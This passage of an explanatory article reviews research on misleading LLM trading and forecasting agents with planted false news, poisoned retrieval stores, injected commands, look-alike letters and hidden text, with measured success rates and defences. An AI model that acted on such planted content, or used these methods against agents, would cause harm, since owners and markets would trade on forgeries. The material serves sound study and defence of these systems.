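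- Anomaly detection on embeddings, the vectors that the retriever uses, brought it down to 20%. It looks at the vectors of incoming documents and flags unusual patterns.
- Access controls and output monitoring, which checks the answer before anyone sees it, did far worse than anomaly detection. Neither daily.dev nor aminerj's forum comments give a separate figure for either one.

All five together left 10%. In the forum, aminerj doesn't say how many runs any of these percentages are based on, so the difference between 95% and 85% could easily be chance. The fall to 20% is large enough to take more seriously, at least for this one setup.

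This detection method probably would not carry over to a news archive. aminerj says he detected several documents that arrived together, lay very close to one another in the vector space and cited each other. Genuine breaking news looks much the same. When a finance chief really resigns, dozens of near-identical articles arrive within the hour, and a filter that blocked them would keep important news from the agent when it most needed it. A reader made a similar objection, noting that honest collections are full of overlapping documents, and added that comparing every new passage with every old one gets slower as the store grows. Attacks that use only one document are also a problem, because a single forgery forms no cluster.

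A simpler check would have caught this forgery. The retrieved passages gave the model two revenue figures for the same company and period, one about a third of the other. An ordinary program could compare such figures and hold the report for a person to review whenever they differ by that much. This would not help in the runs where forgeries have displaced every genuine passage. It would also stop some honest restatements, but an analyst should look at a restatement that large anyway. aminerj suggested that a model that reasons step by step might notice the conflict unaided, but he had not tested one.

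### Who can write to the store

The most common complaint on the forum was that the attack requires a knowledge base that is already compromised. The complaint also applies to the academic work. Zou and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues all put the forged texts into the store themselves, and Lu and colleagues state that whether a real system would grant such access is outside their study. The success rates above therefore apply only once the forged texts are in the store. If one forged upload in ten gets in, an attack that works 90% of the time from there works 9% of the time overall.

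That discount may be small, however, because many people in an ordinary firm can write to the store without thinking of it as a privilege. aminerj lists anyone who can edit a page on the company's internal wiki, add to its documentation, or submit a support ticket that the system takes in. Support tickets matter most here because customers write them. Shared drives and chat archives give even more people access if the firm indexes them.

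This also answers the reader's quip. A junior employee who can edit the wiki has no authority to change the company's revenue figure, and couldn't change it in a conventional accounting database. But once an agent treats the wiki as evidence about revenue, anyone who can edit a page can influence the agent's figure. The company never decided to grant that influence, so it probably isn't reviewing it. The employee doesn't need to be malicious. Another reader expected much of the trouble to come from staff who run AI tools carelessly and save the output, and aminerj agreed that outdated and mistaken documents are a more common risk than planted ones.

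Other routes into the store need no permission from the firm. If a fund's system files incoming email there, an attacker only has to send an email, which is all the Vinci forger did to reach Bloomberg. One forum reader whose product used emails as context had to add a layer to detect planted instructions, but a detector like that would miss a forged results announcement, which contains no instructions.

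Public sources are even more exposed. An attacker can edit the articles in a store built from Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, which they call conservative, that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of its documents. For a store built from the web, they name fake news and purpose-built websites. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Ron Stoner describes a test that combined a website with a Wikipedia edit. He invented a championship for himself in the card game 6 Nimmt!, published the claim on one website, and cited that website in one Wikipedia edit, to see whether models that search the web would repeat it as fact. He chose a subject on which the models had no prior information. An attacker spreading a rumour about an obscure company's finance chief would have the same advantage.

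## A trading agent that reads false reports about a company's executives

The systems in the PoisonedRAG experiments answered questions, so an attack succeeded when the answer was false. A trading agent produces an order, and a false report can leave that order unchanged even if the model accepts the report as true. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, published in October 2026, Wang and Saxena measured how often false text changes the order. Their invented events include a chief executive's arrest and two versions of a finance chief's departure, so the experiment closely resembles the pump maker's story. However, they put each false item directly into the text that the agent reads, so the experiment doesn't test whether a retriever would select it.

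### The agent and the measure of success

The agent consists of about 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Its prompt describes a trend follower, which leans towards buying when a share price is above its recent averages and towards selling when it is below them. Wang and Saxena chose a cheap model because, they argue, a private investor's agent has to check many stocks a day at almost no cost, and a model that reasons at length would answer too late to profit from the news. This argument fits a day trader's agent better than one that reviews a portfolio every morning, which can take a few minutes to answer.

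They tested the agent on 15 US stocks with real daily prices, and the whole study covers about 10,000 decisions. For each stock they recorded the agent's normal decision, then added one false item to its news and asked again, ten times in the main test. An attack succeeded if the action $\alpha$ (buy, sell or hold) or the number of shares $q$ differed from the normal decision:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbb{I}\big((\alpha,q)_r\neq(\alpha,q)_{\text{normal}}\big)$$

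$R$ is the number of repeats. In 95% of the successes the action changed, and in the rest the order changed by at least 67 shares.

The formula counts any changed decision, including those that went in a direction the forger didn't intend. This matters little, because in a separate test of 22 invented events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the false news suggested, and most of the others were planned purchases that the agent cancelled after bad news.

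To rule out chance, Wang and Saxena reran the normal prompt 150 times without the false item, and the decision never changed. The presence of extra text, true or false, cannot alone explain the effect, because small changes to the wording of the same claim removed it in another of their tests.

### False news compared with injected commands

False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, and injected commands changed it in 14%. One of the four types of command was meant to make the agent misuse its tools, but this agent has none, so that type could not work as intended. Without it, injected commands changed the decision in 16% of runs.

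Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's fixed goal. In their account, the model mostly ignores a command because it competes with the agent's standing instructions. But the agent is instructed to use news, so it applies its normal rules to the fabricated bad news and makes the decision the forger wanted. They cite earlier work in which similar commands succeeded at least 90% of the time against general-purpose models, which have no trading policy to follow.

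This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. In the main test, a label marked the added text as adversarial. That label might reduce the effect of a command more than that of a news item, and Wang and Saxena inserted text without the label only when testing false news. The agent's resistance to commands also varied by stock. Commands never changed its decision on Apple and three other stocks, but they changed it in more than half the runs on Amazon and on Nebius, an AI cloud company.

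The 62% is an average over five types of text, some quite unlike a fabricated article. The type most like one reports a single invented event, and it succeeded in 79% of runs. A fake panel of technical indicators succeeded in 65%, and a fake agreement among several sources in 62%. Vague claims about the mood of the market succeeded in just over half, as did a type that gives the agent a few selected facts and an instruction to consider nothing else, which is close to an injected command.

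### Two versions of a finance chief's departure

Two of the invented events changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repeats. One was the chief executive's arrest, and the other was the finance chief's resignation after admitting that the company had inflated its revenue. Each report was about 30 words long and did not name the company, so the agent could connect it to a stock only because it appeared in that stock's news. When Wang and Saxena added the stock's ticker symbol, both reports still changed the decision every time. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of stocks affected runs from 78% to 100%.

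In the test of 22 events, a false report that a finance chief had suddenly left without admitting anything changed the agent's decision in only 44% of runs. Across all the events, false reports worked in every repeat for nearly half of the combinations of event and stock, so the report of the exit probably worked reliably on some stocks and rarely or never on others.

The report with the admission had more than twice the effect of the report with the resignation alone, but it is not yet clear how much of that gap comes from the admission. Wang and Saxena did not test the same report with and without it. The two reports also differed in wording, and they tested them on different trading days, with ten repeats per stock for one and three for the other. Some of the gap may therefore have nothing to do with how convincing the reports were.

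### How the agent's position affects the figures

The agent held no shares in these tests, and its prompt defines selling as closing a position it already has. Suppose its normal decision about the pump maker is to hold, meaning in this case to stay out. If it then reads that the finance chief has left, the sensible response is still to stay out. The decision has not changed, so the attack counts as a failure even though the agent may have accepted the story. Good news is different, because it can prompt a purchase that the agent had not planned. In the 22-event test, good news did score higher than comparable bad news:

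| Subject | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Better than expected, 71% | Worse than expected, 22% |
| Takeover | Friendly approach, 78% | Blocked by the US Justice Department, 40% |
| Payouts | Share buyback, 67% | Dividend cut, 42% |
| New drug | Approved, 80% | Rejected, 71% |
| Executives | One buys the company's shares, 78% | Finance chief leaves, 44% |

This cannot be the full explanation, because the drug rejection was also bad news and worked nearly as often as the approval. Still, the 44% rate for the finance chief's exit is poor evidence that the agent doubted the report.

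The same definition of selling also makes the perfect score for the other resignation harder to interpret. On ten of the 15 stocks, the agent's normal decision was to hold, so for bad news to count as a success, the agent presumably answered "sell" for shares it did not own. A broker might reject that order or treat it as a short sale, which the prompt does not provide for. The model clearly reacted to the story on those ten stocks, but a trade might not have followed. On the other five, the agent had been about to buy, and the false report cancelled the purchase or changed its size.

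Which kinds of falsehood work also depends on the decision the agent would normally make. Wang and Saxena found that the fake indicator panel changed 91% of hold decisions but only 12% of buy decisions, probably because the genuine indicators in the prompt already supported buying. Invented events changed 69% of hold decisions and every buy decision. Such differences help explain why the overall success rate varied more between companies, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, than between types of false text.

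In a further test, Wang and Saxena gave the agent shares to start with. False items changed 58% of its decisions when it owned nothing and none when it owned the stock. An agent that owned shares would normally sell them anyway, whether they had gained or lost money, so a false scandal could hardly change its decision. Wang and Saxena are careful not to call this robustness. In the pump maker example, the fund owns shares and would normally keep them. An agent in that position might well sell after reading a false report of a resignation, but the experiment did not test this case.

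### Larger models and other vendors

Wang and Saxena next tested five of the false texts, including the arrest and the resignation with the admission, on larger OpenAI models, using five stocks. The overall success rate was 65% with GPT-4o-mini, 44% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5, which reasons before it answers.

GPT-4o never acted on the fake indicators or the fake agreement among sources. Wang and Saxena attribute this to GPT-4o detecting the conflict with the genuine indicators in its prompt. Those indicators can't be used to check whether an executive has been arrested, and GPT-4o did almost as badly as the small model on the two false reports about executives, changing its decision in 93% of runs.

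With GPT-5, the rate for the two executive reports fell to 43%. The reports never changed its decision on Apple or Microsoft, where it owned no shares and its normal decision was to hold. On the other three stocks, which Wang and Saxena say it already owned, they changed its decision in between 33% and 100% of runs. Wang and Saxena conclude that reasoning helps only narrowly, but the Apple and Microsoft results may not show that it helps at all. A model that believed the reports and read its prompt carefully would also have held, because it had no shares to sell. The prompt asks for a brief explanation with each decision, which could help show whether GPT-5 doubted the news or simply followed the rules. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4o on the fake indicators, acting on them 60% of the time, though each of these figures comes from only 15 runs.

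Another test compared models from three vendors and presented the false item in two ways. It appeared either at the end of the news under the adversarial label, or first and unlabeled, like an ordinary headline. The table gives the share of runs in which the action changed.

| Model | Labelled, last | Unlabelled, first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 70% | 70% |
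| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 46% |

A firm that tested Claude only with labelled items would conclude that the model was immune. A forger would not label a false story, so the right-hand column is the one to plan around. The item's position changed along with the label, so the test cannot separate their effects. The rates also come from the 12 invented events that had worked best against GPT-4o-mini, on three stocks, so a typical false story would probably have less effect. Still, the rates suggest that the main results, which all come from labelled items, are if anything too low for GPT-4o-mini.

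### Added headlines and cautious settings

A real feed contains many stories, so Wang and Saxena tested whether other news would weaken the effect of the false one. They added between 12 and 240 ordinary headlines to the feeds of three stocks, and the attack succeeded every time.

The added headlines did little to compete with the false story, however. Wang and Saxena drew them from a pool of 12 artificial items about the wider economy, none of which dealt with the company or contradicted the false claim. The test shows that the agent can find one dramatic item about a company among irrelevant ones, which is part of what its owner wants from it. A more useful question, which Wang and Saxena leave to future work, is whether an agent that read both the false story and the company's denial would still trade.

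The agent checked which company a story was about. When given a false report that named a different company, it changed its decision only 7% of the time on average. Most of those changes involved Nvidia, which the agent seems to have connected with news about other technology companies. A forger therefore has to write a separate story for each target.

Conservative trading rules kept false reports from prompting the agent to trade, but a false scandal could still stop it from buying. Wang and Saxena tested ten invented events on five stocks under three versions of the rules. Under the aggressive version, which tells the agent to trade whenever the trend is clear, the false reports succeeded 70% of the time. They succeeded 55% of the time under the medium version and 28% under the conservative version, which allows a trade only with high confidence. With conservative rules, they never changed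 a decision on Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia, where the agent would normally have held. On Amazon and Tesla, where it would have bought, they succeeded 70% of the time, the same as with medium rules.

### What the forced trades were worth

To put a dollar value on the changed decisions, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow another $10,000. Each item of false good news led it to buy about $16,000 of shares, roughly 80% of its buying power.

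The $16,000 figure applies only to purchases. False bad news made the agent sell or stay out of the market, so the figure does not measure what the owner would lose from a false report of a resignation. The figure also depends on borrowing. Interactive Brokers does not allow margin loans in its autonomous partition, so the same agent there would have had half as much to spend.

A single false item barely affected the account's final value. Averaged over the six stocks, good news left the account $30 better off and bad news left it $125 better off. Repeated false items had larger effects, but whether they helped or hurt depended on the market. Shares in most of the six companies rose, so repeated good news left the account $1,309 better off on average, mainly because of one stock, Micron. But it also increased the account's largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Repeated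 bad news cost the account $309 on average because the agent missed part of the rise.

Wang and Saxena point out that the forger earns nothing directly from these trades. To profit, someone would have to use their own capital to trade ahead of the agents or against them. Wang and Saxena worry more about thousands of agents reading the same feed and buying together. The replay cannot test this because its orders don't affect the price.

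### Edited news about Bitcoin

Small changes to genuine news can mislead a trading agent, just as invented stories can. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited real news, for example by changing a figure or the cause given for a price move. One kind of edit changes only the tone, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. Their software kept edits that stayed close to the original and got past a detector, and it favoured the kinds that had already changed the agent's decisions.

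Unlike Wang and Saxena's agent, this one searched a pool of genuine and edited news items and remembered what it had read and done. Liu and colleagues ran it on Bitcoin for 60 days in March and April 2023 and added edited items every day. On average, 69% of the items it retrieved were false, yet its decision differed from its normal decision on only 16 of the 60 days (26.67%).

The 69% is a share of the retrieved items. Exposure, the share of runs in which any false item reaches the model, must have been higher, and was probably close to 100%. This is partly because the software could produce one false version of every genuine item, so nearly half the pool may have been false. A forger with only one false story about a finance chief could not expect exposure anywhere near this high.

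An edited story can match the agent's search well without giving it a reason to trade differently. Items from one rival method, for example, made up 73% of what the agent retrieved but changed its decision on only nine days.

The attack reduced the agent's gain only slightly, from 23.50% with genuine news to 22.27%. Three rival attacks changed fewer decisions and raised its gain to between 40% and 53%. The test covered one asset over two months, so a few lucky trades can decide such results. Liu and colleagues also don't report repeat runs like Wang and Saxena's 150, so random variation may explain some of the 16 days on which the agent's decision changed. Because the agent has a memory, one changed decision could also have led to others.

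One component of the attack edits the agent's own prompt, for example to make it overconfident. Editing the prompt requires inside access, which someone who only publishes news does not have. Without this component, the decision changed on 14 days instead of 16, so the edited news accounted for most of the changes.

Liu and colleagues also gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past. The decision then changed on 11 days. They credit the price history with helping the agent resist misleading news. But the share of false items among the news it retrieved also fell, from 69% to 42%, so the agent may have done better partly because it read less false news. Price history would also help little against a false report of a resignation, because a genuine resignation can surprise the market too, and an agent that distrusts any news at odds with recent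 prices would discount both.

### Headlines altered on a single day

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) presents two attacks that alter one company's headlines on one day without showing human readers an invented event. In one, the attacker replaces letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so that the system no longer recognises which company a headline is about. In the other, the attacker adds a phrase about losses and layoffs that a web page hides from readers but a program can still collect.

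In their system, the language model matches each headline to a company and scores how positive it is, but it does not decide what to trade. A formula combines an average of the last seven days' scores with a price forecast from a separate model. Without an attack, the system gained 19.22% over 14 months, trading ten large US stocks with $1 million.

The most quoted result is a 17.7-percentage-point drop in returns, which would have left a gain of about 1.5%. Rizvani and colleagues call this a reduction in annual returns, but they measured it over the full 14 months. It is also the worst result from thousands of simulations, one for each combination of stock and day with news to alter, and came from altering the headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. On average, the look-alike letters lowered the return by 3.7 points and the hidden text lowered it by 3.2. Some attacks raised the return,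 including one that altered Nvidia's headlines the next day and raised it by 4.6 points. A single changed trade affects how much money the system has for later ones, so a small early difference can grow in either direction.

These averages are for FinBERT, a small model specialised in finance. Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other models. With look-alike letters, the attack affected the system on 8% of days using OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, 45% using GPT-5, and about 80% or higher using the three finance models. The more resistant models were not the most profitable ones without an attack, so an owner who chooses by past returns may pick a vulnerable one.

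An ordinary program can fix much of this problem before a model reads the headline. Rizvani and colleagues wrote one that converts the look-alike letters back to normal ones, and it stopped every such attack they tested, in under a tenth of a second per headline. They warn that other symbols and ways of hiding text would get past it.

### Why the results differ so much

| | Wang and Saxena | Liu and colleagues | Rizvani and colleagues |
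|---|---|---|---|
| False content | Mostly short invented claims | Small edits to genuine news | Look-alike letters or hidden text |
| How it reaches the model | Placed in the prompt | Retrieved by search | Altered in the headline feed |
| Who decides the trade | The language model | The language model | A formula |
| Main measure | Changed decisions | Changed decisions | Lost return |
| Main result | 62% | 26.67% | 17.7 points at worst, 3 to 4 on average |

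The 62% and the 26.67% are both rates of changed decisions, but the agents read very different false news. A chief executive's arrest is dramatic, while a slightly altered growth figure gives an agent little reason to change its decision. In Wang and Saxena's 22-event test, where the false text only described a changing mood around a stock, the success rate was 26%. That rate's closeness to Liu and colleagues' figure means little, because the assets, agents and dates differed. But the drop from 62% suggests that the content of the false news accounts for a good part of the gap between the two studies.

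The 17.7 points cannot be compared with either percentage, because a changed decision may make or lose money. In all three studies, some attacks left the victim with more money. An owner who watches only the account balance could therefore miss an attack for months, and would do better to record which news items each trade relied on.

All three experiments used historical prices, and no orders reached a market. Most of the models tested were small, cheap or several generations old, and the results for GPT-5 are too mixed to show what a newer model would do. Rizvani and colleagues asked 27 people who work in financial technology whether manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and 24 called it somewhat or very realistic. These answers are a small group's opinions about plausibility and do not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

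The biggest unknown for the pump maker is whether the agent would see the false resignation. Wang and Saxena placed their items in the prompt, and Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines that the system was certain to read. Liu and colleagues included a search, but they filled the pool with false items every day. None of these studies measured how likely the model is to receive a single fabricated article published once among thousands of genuine ones.

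## One false article in the archive of a forecasting system

Zhang and Stadie ran that missing test by putting one fabricated article into an archive of several thousand genuine news passages and letting forecasting systems search the archive. They recorded how often a model received the article and how often the forecast then reversed. Simple systems found the article in 2% to 15% of runs. Systems modelled on two leading AI forecasters, which search far more widely, found it in about 90%.

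### The questions and the two tests

A forecasting system reads the news and returns a number, doing everything a trading agent does except place the order. Zhang and Stadie asked their system 183 questions about stocks, such as what a share would return over the next five days, and 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases. The yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, and from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on such outcomes. Each question was dated between February and August 2026, and the system could search only a frozen archive of news from the two weeks before that date.

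For every question, Zhang and Stadie decided in advance which way the attacker would push the forecast, then had a language model write a report of an invented event that supported that direction. One such event was a large regulatory fine against Disney. A system had forecast that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After finding the report through its own search, it forecast a 2.4% fall.

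Every article about a stock used in the tests had already moved a separate screening model in the intended direction. A careless hoax might therefore have less effect than these articles did.

They ran two tests with these articles. In one, they placed an article at the top of the passages the model reads, much as Wang and Saxena did with their false items, which shows how a model responds to an article it has certainly read. In the other, they added the article to the archive, where the system might or might not find it.

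### After the model has read the article

The main measure is reversal. Let $a$ be the direction the attacker wants, $+1$ for up and $-1$ for down, and let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the forecasts without and with the article:

$$\text{reversal}=\Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(y_1)=a \;\big|\; \operatorname{sign}(y_0)=-a\big]$$

Only forecasts that pointed in the opposite direction from the article count, so the attacker gets no credit when the system's forecast already pointed the same way. For a yes-or-no question, the direction is whether the forecast is above or below 50%.

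When given the article directly, models reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that opposed it and 74% of the opposing forecasts on market questions. The stock figure pools Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 75% of its stock forecasts and Grok 4.20 reversed 97%. Among the market questions, forecasts reversed much more often on politics (88%) and economics (83%) than on sports (51%).

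Some of these reversals would have happened anyway. A model's answers vary from run to run, and many stock forecasts are so close to zero that a small change flips the sign. When Zhang and Stadie reran the system without any false article, 17% of the opposing stock forecasts changed sides. The market forecasts were steadier, with only 5% changing sides in runs where the search had missed the article.

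The article reversed even forecasts large enough to act on, meaning at least 0.5 percentage points over one day or 1.5 over five for a single stock. The system started with an opposing forecast of this size on 83 stock questions, and the article reversed 76% of them. It had less effect on forecasts over longer periods. On a separate set of ForecastBench stock questions, it reversed 72% of forecasts seven days ahead and 54% of those thirty days ahead.

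Zhang and Stadie also checked whether any new article would have had the same effect. They took a genuine article that the system had not retrieved, put it in the same top position, and counted how often the decision changed between up, down and too small to act on. The genuine article changed 22% of stock decisions, while the fabricated one changed 64%. On the market questions, where a decision is either yes or no, the rates were 17% and 52%.

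They conclude that the invented claim causes most of the effect, and the presence of an extra document only about a third. That seems right, but the control is weak evidence about the effect of falsehood itself. Nobody wrote the genuine articles to support one answer to the question, and probably few were as dramatic as a surprise fine. A true report of the same fine would probably have moved the forecast just as far, and the system's owner would have wanted it to.

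### How often each system found the article

When Zhang and Stadie left the article in the archive, the rates differed widely. The table shows exposure on the stock questions, which is the share of runs in which the article appeared in the text a model read.

| System | How it searches | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | One search by meaning | 2% |
| Iterative | Up to three searches, with reasoning in between | 3% |
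| Corrective | One search, then the model discards passages it grades as incorrect | 3% |
| Multi-query | Three searches, merged into five passages | 4% |
| Hybrid | One search by words and meaning, with a second model rescoring the results | 15% |
| AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | Ten agents with up to six searches each, plus a supervisor | 88% |
| Grok system, rebuilt | Eight runs with up to six searches each | 90% |

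The two large systems ran on only 60 of the 183 questions, and on those 60 the hybrid system found the article 17% of the time.

Most of the simple systems failed to retrieve the false article because the archive held many genuine passages about the same company, and a search by meaning did not rank the false one above them. The hybrid retriever also matches exact words, and its second model ranks a passage higher if it is about the exact company and event in question. Its success rate ranged from 7% in the June archive to 29% in the July one, depending on what else was in the news.

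Plentiful genuine coverage can make a forecasting system much less likely to find a false article. Nineteen of the market questions were about whether a price would be above some level on a given date. The archive held so many genuine price reports that the hybrid system found the fabricated article only 5% of the time. When a model did read the article, the article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts. If few journalists write about the pump maker, there won't be enough genuine coverage to protect it in this way.

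### Why wide search finds more false news

The large systems search widely because searching improves their forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when the system answered them, it scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without, so without search it did worse than a constant 50% forecast.

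Individual forecasts also vary a lot, because an agent can miss a key fact or rely on the wrong precedent. So Alur and colleagues run ten agents, each with its own searches, and average their forecasts. A supervisor then looks for disagreements between them, runs further searches and can replace the average.

The same design gives a false article many chances to get in. Suppose each of ten agents had the hybrid system's 17% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agent found it would be

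$$1-(1-0.17)^{10}\approx 84\%$$

The real agents are not independent, since one model writes all their queries, but each can search up to six times. The variety of the queries matters more than their number. Ten identical searches of a frozen archive would all return the same five passages. Ten agents searching for earnings, rivals, lawsuits and management will together cover most of what anyone has written about a company.

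In a related test, publishing eight reworded versions of the same false report raised the hybrid system's exposure only from 21% to 28%. The versions competed for the same search, so if one ranked too low, the others usually did too. Four articles that covered one event from different angles, such as the company's earnings or its rivals, raised exposure from 25% to 59%, while four with the same angle left it at 25%. Reversals also rose with the varied set, from 26% to 42%, but with only 44 questions, that increase could be due to chance.

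This means that posting thirteen similar articles about earthquake damage instead of one probably did little to make the soda-ash investor's first hit in an agent's search more likely, though the articles could crowd out other news once a search reached them.

### Separating the article's effect from chance

A forger needs the system to find the article and the model to follow it. For the hybrid system, 76% of opposing stock forecasts reversed when it found the article, and 20% reversed when it did not. With exposure at 15%, the overall rate works out at

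$$0.15\times 76\%+0.85\times 20\%\approx 11\%+17\%=28\%$$

About 17 of those 28 percentage points come from runs in which no model saw the article. Roughly 20% of opposing forecasts would have reversed by chance without the article, so publishing it added about 8 points. Quoting 28% as the attack's success rate would overstate its effect more than threefold.

On the 60 shared stock questions, the hybrid system and the rebuilt AIA Forecaster both reversed 33% of opposing forecasts when they did their own searches. The hybrid system rarely found the false article, so most of its reversals were due to chance, whereas the AIA Forecaster nearly always found it. The AIA Forecaster's average of ten forecasts should also vary less by chance than a single forecast. In a separate test, rerunning a system that takes the median of eight forecasts reversed only 9%. If chance reversals are similarly rare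 in the AIA Forecaster, the article accounts for about 24 of its 33 percentage points.

The reversal rate of 33% is much lower than one might expect from 88% exposure, because a run counts as exposed even if only one of the ten agents found the article, and the other nine can pull the average back. When Zhang and Stadie forced the article into every agent's first search, reversal rose to 54%. In the Grok system, which ran on Grok 4.20, forcing the article raised reversal from 41% to 93%. Both systems did worse on political questions, reversing 63% and 74% of opposing forecasts without any forcing.

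The choice of model affected these rates more than the choice between the two large systems. With the three Flash-class models (Gemini, GLM and GPT-5.6), the two systems reversed 54% and 60% of opposing stock forecasts after forced exposure, compared with 80% for a single search and forecast. The systems reversed fewer partly because each agent read the article among about 22 passages instead of five. With Grok 4.20, both systems reversed more than 90%, nearly as many as a single call to the model.

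### Why average accuracy can hide the damage

The attack did not lower forecast accuracy on the stock questions, though a system's owner might expect it to. With the article placed in the model's context, the share of forecasts that got the direction right went from 48% to 52%, a difference well within chance.

The average conceals two large changes that cancel out. On 87 questions, the price later moved against the article, and accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. On the other 96, the price happened to move the way the article implied, and accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. Together they give

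$$\frac{87}{183}\times 15\%+\frac{96}{183}\times 86\%\approx 52\%$$

The forger was guessing which way the price would move and was right about half the time. The forecaster was now right mostly when the forger had guessed correctly. An owner who traded on its forecasts would in effect be making the trades the forger chose, even though the forecaster's accuracy record looked normal. Zhang and Stadie found the same pattern on ForecastBench's stock questions, where accuracy fell from 51% to 27% when the article was wrong and rose from 59% to 88% when it was right.

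They conclude that accuracy is no longer a useful measure of harm under this attack. That is fair for short-term share prices, but it holds only if the forecaster has no skill to begin with. These systems were right 48% of the time before the attack, about as accurate as a coin toss. A system that was normally right 65% of the time would drop towards 50% under sustained attack, and its owner could notice the decline.

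### Two false articles that contradict each other

Zhang and Stadie also tried to make a forecasting model useless by confusing it. On 41 stock questions, they gave it two fabricated articles with opposite implications, expecting it to hedge.

The system became more decisive with both false articles in context. Only 31% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68% without false news and about the same as with one article. The typical forecast was nearly twice its normal size. Its direction followed the first article in 44% of runs, down from 86% when that article appeared alone. A forger who plants both articles can therefore produce a confident forecast but can no longer choose its direction.

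In one example, one article reported an invented supply contract between Texas Instruments and Apple, and the other an invented antitrust lawsuit against Texas Instruments. The model normally forecast a gain of 0.6%. It forecast a gain of 4.0% when the contract was listed first and a loss of 6.5% when the lawsuit was. Order usually mattered less than this. Across all the questions, moving an article from second place to first made a difference of about nine percentage points, and the content of the two articles mattered more.

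The prompt may have contributed, since it required the model to always give a number. But a forecast near zero would have been enough, and the model often gave one when it had only genuine news. The AIA Forecaster did somewhat better because opposing forecasts from its agents partly cancelled out when averaged. Even so, the share of its forecasts that were too small to act on fell from 76% without false news to 61% with it.

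In the Texas Instruments example, the articles about a contract and a lawsuit could both be true, and a human analyst might also decide that one outweighs the other. The pump maker's denial, however, would contradict the report of the resignation. Like Wang and Saxena, Zhang and Stadie leave open what an agent does when it reads a false report together with the company's denial.

### The same attack on small open models

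Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, studied the same kind of attacker with much weaker forecasters and a far bigger archive of 17.4 million articles from about 10,600 publishers. They asked the system 500 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench and let it see only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before each question's date. The crawl date is a better safeguard than the date printed on an article, which in this collection could be as late as 2029.

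Lu and Zhang's forecasters used two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The system writes several search queries, retrieves up to 20 articles, uses the model to rate their relevance, summarises the most relevant, and takes the median of five forecasts. Lu and Zhang added between one and ten fabricated articles per question. The table shows results for the basic forecaster when the fabricated articles favoured "yes". The last column divides the number of articles by the share of forecasts that flipped.

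| Fabricated articles per question | Forecasts flipped to "yes" | Articles written per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 70% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 74% | 6.8 |
| 10 | 89% | 11.2 |

The first fabricated article added to the archive causes most of the change in a forecast. A forger with a fixed number of articles would therefore flip more forecasts by spreading them over many questions, and would publish ten on one subject only if that forecast mattered a great deal. The effect also depends on where the articles rank in the search results. Among runs with five fabricated articles, the forecast probability rose by 26 percentage points when one of them ranked first, by 8 when the highest-ranked one was seventh or lower, and hardly at all when the search found none.

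As in the stock tests, some of these flips are noise. A plain rerun flipped 12% of forecasts. Five articles written to give both sides equal weight flipped 30% of the eligible forecasts upwards, which leaves about 44 points of the 74% attributable to the slant. The true effect may be larger, because the balanced articles were not very neutral. The one Lu and Zhang print, about the cryptocurrency company Tether, mentions subpoenas from two regulators and a reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion. They did not run the balanced test with only one article, so the 56% can be compared only with the 12% from the rerun.

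Lu and Zhang found that extra articles helped considerably, while Zhang and Stadie found that eight copies barely helped. The results are compatible because Lu and Zhang's articles took different editorial angles, which made them more like the varied set than the copies. Their system also retrieved 84% of the fabricated articles, despite the size of the archive. It kept up to 20 search results instead of five, and many of its questions were about narrow subjects, such as whether Nice would win the French football league. When a system retrieves the fabricated articles, each additional one increases their share of what the model reads.

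Lu and Zhang also built a more careful version of the forecaster, which kept only highly relevant articles, five at most, and was told to distrust speculative or single-source reports. It forecast better than the basic version when there was no attack, but attacks shifted its forecasts more. Five fabricated articles pushing towards "yes" raised its forecast probability by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with about 22 for the basic version, and flipped 77% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74%. The model had rated the fabricated articles as more relevant than the genuine ones, so the stricter limit mainly removed genuine news. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it kept were fabricated, compared with 4.1 of up to ten in the basic version. Changing the publisher's name on the articles from a major news agency to an obscure website made almost no difference to the forecasts.

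These forecasters were inaccurate even before the attacks. The basic one had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than answering 50% to every question. Only 15% of the questions resolved as "yes", so answering 15% every time would have scored a better 0.127. Articles that pushed towards "yes" worsened the score to 0.45. Articles that pushed towards "no" improved it to 0.22 because "no" was usually correct, so an owner who checked only the score would have seen that attack as an improvement.

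### No test on the live web

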